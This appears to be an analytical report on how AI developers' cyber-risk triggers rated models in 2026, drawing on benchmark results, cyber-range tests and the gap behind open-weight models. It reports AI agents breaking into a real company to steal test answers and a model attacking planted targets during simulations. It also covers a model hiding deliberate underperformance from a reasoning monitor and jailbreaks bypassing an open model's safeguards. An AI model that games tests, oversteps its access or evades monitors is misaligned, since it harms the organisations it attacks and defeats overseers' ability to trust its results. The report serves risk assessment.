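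For whole-operation triggers, this incident is much stronger evidence than a cyber range result. The target was a real company, nobody had planted the weaknesses, and the agents reached their goal before staff stopped them. OpenAI concluded that the abilities models had shown in AISI's simulated networks also apply in the real world. But since several models took part, the incident doesn't show that any one of them could have done it alone. It also isn't clear whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target.

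The incident also weakens the case for treating exploit writing as a separate, contained skill. The models were taking an exploit-writing test, but they had the tools and ability to do much more. If nobody had noticed the theft, the stolen answers could have raised their exploit-writing scores, and someone reading those scores would not have known that the models had broken into a company.

An incident like this requires a model that is inclined to attack as well as able to. OpenAI later simulated the test with ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the simulations. Astra, which is a much better hacker and had no part in the July incident, never did. A model that recognised the trap would also have left the targets alone, so the result doesn't prove that Astra is safe.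 Still, only the less capable model attacked, which neither a component trigger nor a whole-operation trigger would have predicted.

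## Did the choice of unit change which models were rated dangerous in 2026?

The choice of unit probably changed the rating of one model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its highest level for hacking, and almost all the evidence it gave was about finding flaws and writing exploits. A developer that counted only complete attacks on organisations would have had much less evidence for that rating. The effect on other models is harder to see, because Anthropic restricted its best hacking models even though its trigger requires complete attacks.

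### The ratings in order

OpenAI judged its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, citing a leap in hacking ability. Two months later it placed the stronger Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower of its two tiers, so Mythos Preview almost certainly did not belong in Tier 2.

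On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of striking test results. It gave Astra a definite rating 25 days later. On 22 September, it rated two weaker models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) notes that the previous model in that line, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated only High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both models it released on 17 November are Critical. The Sol line therefore went from High to Critical in eight weeks.

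The table sets these decisions beside two exploit-writing scores, given as percentages.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Company's decision | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected partners only | 69 | – |
| June | Mythos 5 | Tier 1 | 78 | 28.4 |
| By August | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 78.5 | 30.3 |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 100 | 42.4 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Approaching Tier 2 | – | 30.4 (as Fable 5.1) |
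| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | High | 81.7 | 22.1 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | High | 43.4 | 11.6 |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | – | 48.5 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | – | – |

The two companies' ratings are more similar than their triggers would suggest. Mythos 5 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, so OpenAI would probably have rated it High, not Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a High model. Anthropic added safeguards before releasing Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so customers might not have noticed if the companies had swapped triggers in June.

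OpenAI's High level also covers a wide range of capability. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna as High, though it solved well under half as many ExploitGym challenges as Mythos 5.

### Which condition did Astra meet?

OpenAI didn't specify whether Astra met the skill condition for Critical (zero-day exploits for many hardened systems) or the operation condition (novel attacks from start to finish).

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the company based the rating on the skill condition. When OpenAI announced the rating, it described a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two days later, gives nearly the same description. Neither mentions taking over a network or pursuing an attack to its final aim.

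The evidence fits this reading. The announcement relies on ExploitBench, the newer set of V8 flaws, and two tests that OpenAI's experts ran on real software. The system card adds Irregular's long scenarios, the best public evidence on the operation condition at the time, but OpenAI didn't include them in the case it made on 1 September.

The expert-led tests are the strongest part of that case. In most AI-assisted security research, a person chooses which part of a program to attack, suggests ideas and redirects the model when it gets stuck. OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software, and common tools such as debuggers. Astra also had web access and could run up to 64 subagents.

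In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and chained them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The victim only had to open an HTML file for the attacker to be able to run commands on their computer. This took Astra 29 hours against a version without some of the normal protections, and 12 more against the official release. The experts' only real contribution was noticing the missing protections and asking for a second attempt. This hardly counts as guidance, since an attacker would have noticed the same thing when the exploit failed on a victim's machine.

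In the operating-system test, which took less than 12 hours, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full administrator's rights on a hardened system. According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra combined several flaws, but according to the system card, it found several and used one. The result is the same either way, but outsiders can't check which account is right because OpenAI is withholding the product names and methods while some machines may still be unpatched.

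When OpenAI later assessed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it used only its automated tests, all of which concern finding or exploiting flaws. It kept GPT-6 Sol below Critical after finding no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already rated High. OpenAI could rely on that comparison without deciding what "many" or "hardened" means.

GPT-6 Sol and Astra differed most clearly on unfamiliar flaws. GPT-6 Sol exploited 5.5% of the newly disclosed V8 flaws, and Astra exploited 31.5% in the same comparison (OpenAI's launch announcement had put Astra at 39.0%). On the zero-day challenges of Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Sol broke one target and Astra broke ten. Astra broke four of the five runtimes, the programs that execute other code, but only five of the 14 file parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. So the public evidence that separates a High model from a Critical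 one is about component skills.

### Did Astra break "many" hardened systems?

Irregular's FrontierCyber is the widest test of the skill condition, and it uses real targets. The model might have to read the messages on a phone, run code on a server, or keep its access after a reboot. Since nobody knows the solutions in advance, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as code complexity and the strength of the defences, then sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite.

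OpenAI reports that Astra's 86 successes in 226 challenges (38%) included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One zero-day lets anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But none of the 86 successes was in the Elite band or involved a fully hardened target.

This result doesn't mean that Astra broke 86 separate systems, because several challenges can use the same phone with different objectives or starting positions. Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so solving them doesn't require a zero-day. Irregular chose the challenges to cover a range of difficulty, so 38% isn't an estimate of the share of the world's systems that Astra could break.

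Irregular's result seems to contradict OpenAI's report that Astra broke a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. One possible explanation is that Irregular requires more defences before it calls a target "fully hardened". Another is that Astra had better conditions at OpenAI, where it had web access, dozens of subagents and at least 41 hours for the browser alone. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. If the conditions explain the difference, Irregular's result understates what a patient attacker could do with Astra.

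One hardened browser and one hardened operating system aren't "many", so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could break others. The inference is fairly good. Attackers and defenders have studied browsers and operating-system kernels for decades, so a model that can break both within two days can probably break many systems that have had less attention. The main objection is that Astra had the source code, which attackers usually lack for systems like industrial controllers. Its near-perfect results in reverse engineering suggest that working without source code would slow it down but not stop it.

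These examples may not cover "all severity levels." The browser exploit requires a victim to open a file, and the operating-system exploit requires the attacker to have an account already. The most severe exploits, which make worms possible, require neither. OpenAI lists a worm-like exploit against widely used software among its three catastrophic scenarios for Astra, but it has published no example of Astra building one. The database flaw that Irregular reported comes closest, since it requires no login.

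The figures for GPT-6 Cyber don't settle whether it meets the skill condition, because they cover many flaws in only one operating system and one browser, and the condition is based on the number of systems. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same scaffold. It also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a tool for finding and validating such flaws so that defenders can fix them.

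OpenAI's decision therefore looks right as a precaution, though the company seems to have interpreted its own wording somewhat loosely. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's result and argued that Astra met neither condition.

### Evidence of a complete attack

Three months later, Britain's AI Security Institute published much better evidence on the operation condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no planted route for the model to find. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

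EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested their own hypotheses and wrote their own tools, and AISI called some of this research novel.

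Eleven successes in eleven runs imply a true success rate of at least 71% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. But this is only one network, and an easier one than a large company's. It was smaller than a typical corporate network, had no internet connection, and had no security team on duty. An early configuration error also let the models reach internal resources that AISI had meant to keep off limits, but gave them no login credentials.

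This probably meets the operation condition if strong technical controls are enough to make a network "hardened", even when nobody is watching it. If a hardened organisation must also have people who notice an intruder and respond, nobody has publicly tested Astra against one.

EconoTimes presents the result as agreeing with OpenAI's Critical rating, and defines Critical only as novel, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In September, OpenAI had explained the same rating only in terms of finding and exploiting flaws. Each account accurately describes one of the two conditions for the rating. Because either condition is enough, people can agree that a model is Critical while having quite different dangers in mind. A software company should respond to the condition about finding and exploiting flaws by fixing its code faster, whereas the condition about end-to-end attacks gives a hospital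 more reason to improve its monitoring.

GPT-6 Astra is the same model that OpenAI released in September. The second set of evidence came three months after the first because a suitable test took that long to appear, so the gap doesn't show that Astra learned to write exploits before it could complete attacks. A developer with only a whole-operation trigger might still have rated Astra dangerous in September if it treated a model as over the threshold when it was uncertain, as OpenAI did in August. If it had waited for a test in which Astra completed an attack, it would have released the model before rating it dangerous.

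GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is harder to explain, because the model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, yet OpenAI still listed it as High in its August statement. Another model may have done the hardest work, which would explain the rating. Fortune (2026) reports that a second, unnamed model played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Sol's failure on Zero Energy also fits this explanation.

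### Anthropic's restrictions below Tier 2

Anthropic's trigger concerns complete, autonomous operations, but the company restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to test results on component skills. OpenAI, by contrast, based Astra's rating on component skills but designed the safeguards around whole attacks. It assesses the risk of misuse "at the operation and campaign level" because a user can split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several sessions or accounts. Its catastrophic scenarios are a worm, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money needed to find flaws, write exploits, join the steps together and keep an intrusion going.

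Both companies nonetheless place similar restrictions on ordinary customers. OpenAI blocks large-scale vulnerability research and chained exploit development for people outside its trusted-access programme, and Anthropic blocks exploit development on Fable 5. A criminal who wanted an exploit for the freight company's file-transfer server would have difficulty getting one from either model.

The choice of trigger had a larger effect inside the companies. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, its framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Anthropic may take similar precautions, but its whole-operation trigger doesn't require them for a Tier 1 model. Anthropic could also lift Fable 5's restrictions without violating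 that trigger's terms.

Anthropic's trigger had some influence on its September judgement that Mythos 5.1 was approaching Tier 2, because the reason for that judgement was the model's greater independence. Better exploit writing alone, however large the improvement, wouldn't have been a reason to move a model towards Tier 2, which also requires complete and autonomous operations.

### Each trigger against each model

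The next table applies several companies' triggers to four models, using only published evidence. "Not shown" means no published test comes close enough to establish the ability. "Undecided" means the answer depends on an undefined word or a missing test.

| Trigger | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| OpenAI, Critical: skill condition | Undecided | Undecided | Not shown | Probably met |
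| OpenAI, Critical: operation condition | Not shown | Not shown | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Not shown | Not shown | Undecided | Undecided |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy level of 2024 | Probably met | Probably met | Undecided | Probably met |
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Meta, takeover of a well-protected corporate network | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
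| Amazon | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |

Amazon's component trigger would probably have applied to all four models, and Meta's whole-network threshold to none. The choice of unit explains some of that difference, but the wording about targets also matters. Google DeepMind's old autonomy level also required a complete attack, yet three of the four models would probably have met it because the targets it named were organisations with limited security. A developer could therefore require a complete attack and still have the trigger apply early if the target was easy enough.

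It is unclear whether the two Mythos models meet OpenAI's skill condition because Anthropic's tests measure slightly different things. Few of the open-source programs that Mythos 5 took over in the OSS-Fuzz test would count as hardened critical systems, and the Firefox test doesn't require a model to find the flaw. OpenAI's expert-led tests have no published equivalent for Mythos 5.

Whether Astra meets the Tier 2 definition is undecided because "adaptive persistence" is ambiguous. Astra completed the attack on the Zero Energy range and did novel work on its own, which meets the rest of the definition, but no defenders tried to remove its access. GPT-6.2 Astra's status is undecided for the same reason, since it solved the same range.

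GPT-5.6 Sol is marked "undecided" in several rows only because of the July break-in. Without that incident, the right entry for OpenAI's and Anthropic's whole-operation triggers would be "not shown". Google DeepMind's current threshold is marked "undecided" in every entry because it depends on an estimate of expected harm, which can't be obtained from test scores.

### Other reasons the ratings differ

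No model in this history has formal ratings from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect of the trigger cannot be separated from the effect of the model. Astra came out three months after Mythos 5 and writes better exploits, so it might have received the higher rating even if both companies had used the same trigger.

The tests differ too, and FrontierCyber can't easily serve as a common one because its targets are real products that change. A challenge can become much harder once the vendor learns about a flaw and patches it, while solving the old version takes less skill once the flaw is public. Irregular warns that even results on the same set of challenges aren't comparable if one model was tested in June and another in September. Anthropic's next model would need to be tested on the challenges at the same time as Astra for the comparison to mean much.

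Companies also have a lot of discretion. An internal safety group at OpenAI recommends a rating, and for GPT-6 Sol and Luna it relied on "the totality of the evidence", with no fixed pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform a Critical rating from those that are only informational. This makes the reasoning a little easier to follow, but OpenAI still decides which tests belong on which list.

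A recent incident may have influenced how OpenAI used that discretion. Its August announcement came within weeks of its own models breaking into another company, when a cautious rating was easier to defend than it would have been in the spring. But the rating also set OpenAI back by delaying parts of Astra's development and release.

As models get better at hiding deliberate mistakes, a failed test also becomes weaker support for a rating below the threshold, whether the threshold is based on single skills or complete attacks. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that any model has hidden its hacking ability.

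The cleanest comparison would run both companies' models on the same exploit tests and the same cyber range in the same month, then apply both triggers to the results. AISI expects to test other laboratories' leading models, which would provide part of this comparison. If a Mythos model solved Zero Energy and Anthropic still placed it in Tier 1, the reason would have to be the wording about novelty and persistence, since the model would already have completed an attack by itself.

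## Does a trigger on complete autonomous attacks come too late?

In 2026, a trigger that required an unaided attack on a well-defended organisation would have come too late for exploit writing. By about the end of August, anyone could download a model that was good at writing exploits. AISI's Zero Energy results, the best public evidence that a model could take over a well-protected network alone, came about three months later. The same trigger might still come in time for downloadable models that can run whole attacks, because those models are further behind.

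### The argument that it does

Few of the people who supply evidence on this question write about hazard triggers as such. The forum post on OpenAI's framework argued directly that a threshold based on automation could come too late. Put together with evidence from other writers, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers need time to build safeguards.
2. AI-assisted attacks do serious harm while people still direct part of the work.
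3. Tests understate what models can do.
4. A model's ability can jump between one test and the next.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

A developer that waits for a complete autonomous attack will therefore act after the harm has begun, and may be unable to undo it.

The time that safeguards take is fairly easy to estimate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, a model of the same family with safeguards for general use, nine weeks later. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after publicly warning about it, but had started preparing much earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) said in December that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level. Companies may begin work before they announce anything, so two months is only a rough estimate.

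The espionage campaign of 2025 is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks can do harm before they are fully autonomous. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes another case, in which a lone attacker reportedly used AI for much of a campaign against nine Mexican government organisations. The attacker took hundreds of millions of citizen records in under two months. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects more attacks in which people manage teams of hacking agents and check on them periodically. But Saxe also argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, which is as much a problem for a trigger on exploit writing as for one on full autonomy.

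Tests can understate or overstate a model's ability. IAPS makes a strong case that they understate it for long attacks. It treats results on AISI's ranges as a minimum, because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and better software around the model would improve it further. But ranges without defenders overstate a model's ability, and tests of finding flaws can too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

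The evidence for sudden jumps is stronger. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI saw Astra's advance over a few days of evaluations. Jumps look even more abrupt when a test counts only finished attacks, as GPT-5.6 Sol's and Astra's results on Zero Energy showed.

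The argument that this trigger comes too late is most serious for published weights, because the developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also can no longer monitor use or ban users. People with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

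An early trigger is useful only if the developer has an adequate response to it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In effect, Z.ai acted on component skills, but the early warning achieved little. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their results fit those of Irregular, which found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks.

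OpenAI and Anthropic can still withdraw their models, unless somebody steals the weights. For them, the bigger concern is that another company will publish a model with the same abilities.

### How far behind are downloadable models?

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI in October how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on their index of hacking benchmarks, scored as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Other evidence suggests that the gap varies by hacking skill.

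| Evidence | Downloadable model | Point of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, isolated tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, exploit writing | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |
| Lee and Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
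| Irregular, multi-stage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | About 8 months |

The figures for exploit writing and multi-stage attacks are only the time between releases. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 is similar in kind to Mythos Preview, but don't claim it is equally good. Irregular's comparison is also rough. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for a downloadable model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

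Even so, the pattern is plausible. Downloadable models seem to be four or five months behind on separate skills and seven or eight months behind on long attacks. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that its ranges are weaker evidence than its isolated tasks because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long attack. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, which may have narrowed the gap for that skill more than for others.

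These gaps are longer than the gap for AI in general. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the best downloadable model was 93 days behind on 3 December.

### How much time did each trigger leave?

The next table gives the main dates, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6, which finds over 500 flaws in open-source software | 2 months before |
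| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, a strong exploit writer | – |
| April | Mythos Preview completes "The Last Ones" | Same month |
| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face with nobody directing them | 3 months |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | 4 months |
| Around 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Just under 5 months |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Just under 5 months |
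| Around the start of December | AISI reports that Astra can take over Zero Energy | 8 months |

It isn't clear on which of these dates a model met a whole-operation trigger. For a weakly defended target, the date was probably in April. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) puts it no later than July, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was a complete attack on a real network. But Booz Allen sells cyber services, and several models carried out the break-in. OpenAI's September rating was based mostly on exploit writing. For a hardened target, the best candidate is the date of the Zero Energy results.

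The useful lead time is the gap between the trigger and the day anyone can download the ability, minus the time needed to build safeguards. For exploit writing, a component trigger met in April left just under five months before GLM-5.3's weights were released, or a little under three after subtracting two months for safeguards. A trigger met on 1 September would have come a few days after the weights, and a trigger not met until Zero Energy would have come about three months after them. If the six-to-seven-month gap had applied to exploit writing, the weights would have come out in October or November, and a September trigger would have left barely enough time to build safeguards.

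The result is different for complete attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. If downloadable models take six to seven months to match it, they will do so in March or early April 2027. A trigger met at the start of December would leave three to four months before then, or one to two months after safeguards are built. Downloadable models lag further behind on multi-stage attacks, which would add about another month. Other developers and defenders would have little time, but it might be enough. The trigger would come too late for OpenAI.

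With three months of spare time, many organisations with industrial control systems would also get through only one round of patches before attackers had the model. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of such organisations installed patches at least monthly, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often.

The delay in April came from requiring a hardened target and from the lack of a suitable test, not from requiring a complete attack. The first model that was very good at writing exploits was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a complete attack on a small, undefended network. A developer that required such an attack would therefore have acted in the same month as one that tested exploit writing.

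### The case for waiting

People who object to early triggers have a good case when the trigger is finding software flaws. According to IAPS, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, in work by Google's Project Zero, and reported finds stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. A trigger worded simply as "finds a zero-day" would have applied more than a year before Mythos Preview, to models that added little to what attackers could already do.

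Early triggers can also make people less attentive to warnings. When most new models get the same label, as with OpenAI's broad High level, security teams learn little from it. Early triggers also hinder useful work. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which restricted access denies them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, is probably the best-known sceptic about the harm itself. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that, more than a month later, there was little public sign of much change. This contradicted people such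 as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster".

A rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, and some people called it "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability.

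Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one step of an attack, citing a test by Epoch AI. In that test, described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker still has to get somebody to visit a malicious web page, but criminals have been doing that for decades, so this step protects very few people. The lack of visible catastrophe is better evidence for Lambert's view, though two months is a short time, and victims of espionage can take much longer to notice.

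The months of delay gained by restricting one company's model have some value, even if others will soon publish something similar. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in downloadable models had made the debate about Mythos moot. But according to Fasano and colleagues, the partners with early access to Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure doesn't measure how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed or how many machines became safer.

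The argument for waiting is that complete autonomous attacks are closer to the harm that triggers exist to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum says its members treat full automation as a critical leap because skilled operators are few and have to sleep, while an autonomous system could attack many targets continuously. This is a good reason to have a trigger on complete autonomous attacks, but not to have only that one, because a model that writes exploits for a skilled gang can do great harm even if the gang still needs skilled people to run its attacks.

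### Warning devices that leave the line where it is

Developers can also keep a demanding trigger and try to get advance warning that a model is approaching it. Google DeepMind does this with an alert threshold, a lower score that a model is expected to reach while there is still time to prepare.

Judging by AISI's results, such an alert might give about two months' notice. Opus 4.6, released in February, completed half the steps of "The Last Ones" on average. An alert set at that level would have gone off two months before Mythos Preview finished the range. Anthropic took about that long to prepare Fable 5, so the notice would have been just enough if someone had run the test as soon as Opus 4.6 was ready. This estimate is of little use for judging Google's own alert, because nobody can count steps towards a formal threshold based on expected harm.

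A safety margin works in a similar way, except that the developer acts in full at the lower level. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do a job that takes an expert 20 hours. The developer tests every two months and needs another two months to build safeguards. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of job a model can do grows about 1.8 times (2^(4/4.7)) in those four months, so the developer should act when a model can do a job that takes an expert about 11 hours.

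That margin would not have been enough for Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit writing. Allowing for another such jump raises the factor to 2^(11/4.7), or about 5, and lowers the line to four hours. These figures are only a rough guide, because they combine a trend on isolated tasks with a jump on a different index. But a margin wide enough for the jumps of 2026 would probably bring back most of the problems of an early trigger, including restrictions on many models that pose little danger.

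Forecasts did worse, and they erred in the same direction. Shortly after the Mythos Preview announcement, IAPS used a seven-month gap to predict that foreign adversaries could reach the level of Opus 4.6 by September and of Mythos by November "or sooner". CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3's exploit writing, it matched Mythos about two months before the November date. AISI's estimates of the doubling time also proved too long. A developer that plans around a forecast should therefore use the early end of the range. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 was "approaching" Tier 2 is harder to use, because it had no date and nobody can check it.

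OpenAI treats a model as having reached a risk level when it can't rule that out, and this practice has the best record. In December 2025, it began planning for High about two months before it deployed a model at that level. In August 2026, it applied Critical-level precautions to Astra 25 days before confirming the rating. The practice would also work for a trigger based on whole operations, since the developer would act once its tests could no longer show that the model would fail to complete one. The tests must be difficult, because every good model will pass easy ones, leaving the developer unable to rule anything out.

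The trigger also came too late for the most serious incident. OpenAI's preparations for High mainly addressed misuse of released models, but the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. OpenAI didn't announce until August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in a model.

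## Does a trigger on vulnerability discovery hinder defence?

A trigger on vulnerability discovery can hinder defenders more than other triggers, because defenders and attackers find flaws in the same way. Both read the code, guess where a mistake might be, and test the guess by feeding the program an input. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit. A request to check the freight company's file-transfer software for memory errors could come from the vendor or from the gang, with the same wording and the same code.

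Exploit writing is somewhat easier to classify, since a vendor can often fix a flaw without an exploit. The plans for monitoring misuse in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview put vulnerability detection under "dual use", where harmless use is frequent, and exploit development under "high risk dual use", where offensive use could do significant harm.

Company triggers mostly reflect the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI all pair discovery with exploitation, so a model that could only find flaws wouldn't clearly meet any of their triggers. Most of the hindrance to defenders therefore comes from the safeguards on companies' best hacking models, because those safeguards can block discovery too.

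### From discovery to a repaired machine

Someone who finds a software flaw and wants it fixed usually reports it privately to the maintainers, who reproduce the problem, write a patch and release it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner.

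A delay at any of these stages can help attackers. Before there is a patch, secrecy protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaw. After the patch comes out, every machine that hasn't installed it is open to an N-day attack. IAPS cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The data cover only flaws for which an exploit appeared. The latest figure probably also exaggerates the fall, because flaws disclosed in 2026 but exploited later aren't in the data yet. Even so, installing patches once a quarter is too slow.

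Finding more flaws therefore helps defenders only if they can repair them before attackers find and use the same ones.

### What have defenders found with AI?

The largest defensive effort is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

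Anthropic reported that most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws by late May. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A longer search may explain some of that difference, but the 271 fixes still benefit Firefox users.

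Companies also used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. So restricting the best model may hinder defenders less than one would expect, at least while many easier flaws remain.

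Google and OpenAI have similar projects. Google's Big Sleep looks for flaws, and its CodeMender repairs them. OpenAI's equivalent, Aardvark, does both. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found new flaws in open-source software, but gave no total. OpenAI later launched Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes as combining OpenAI's models with its Codex agent to find flaws, patch them and check the results. The clearest figure for OpenAI's models is still the 81 serious Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

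### More reports than maintainers can handle

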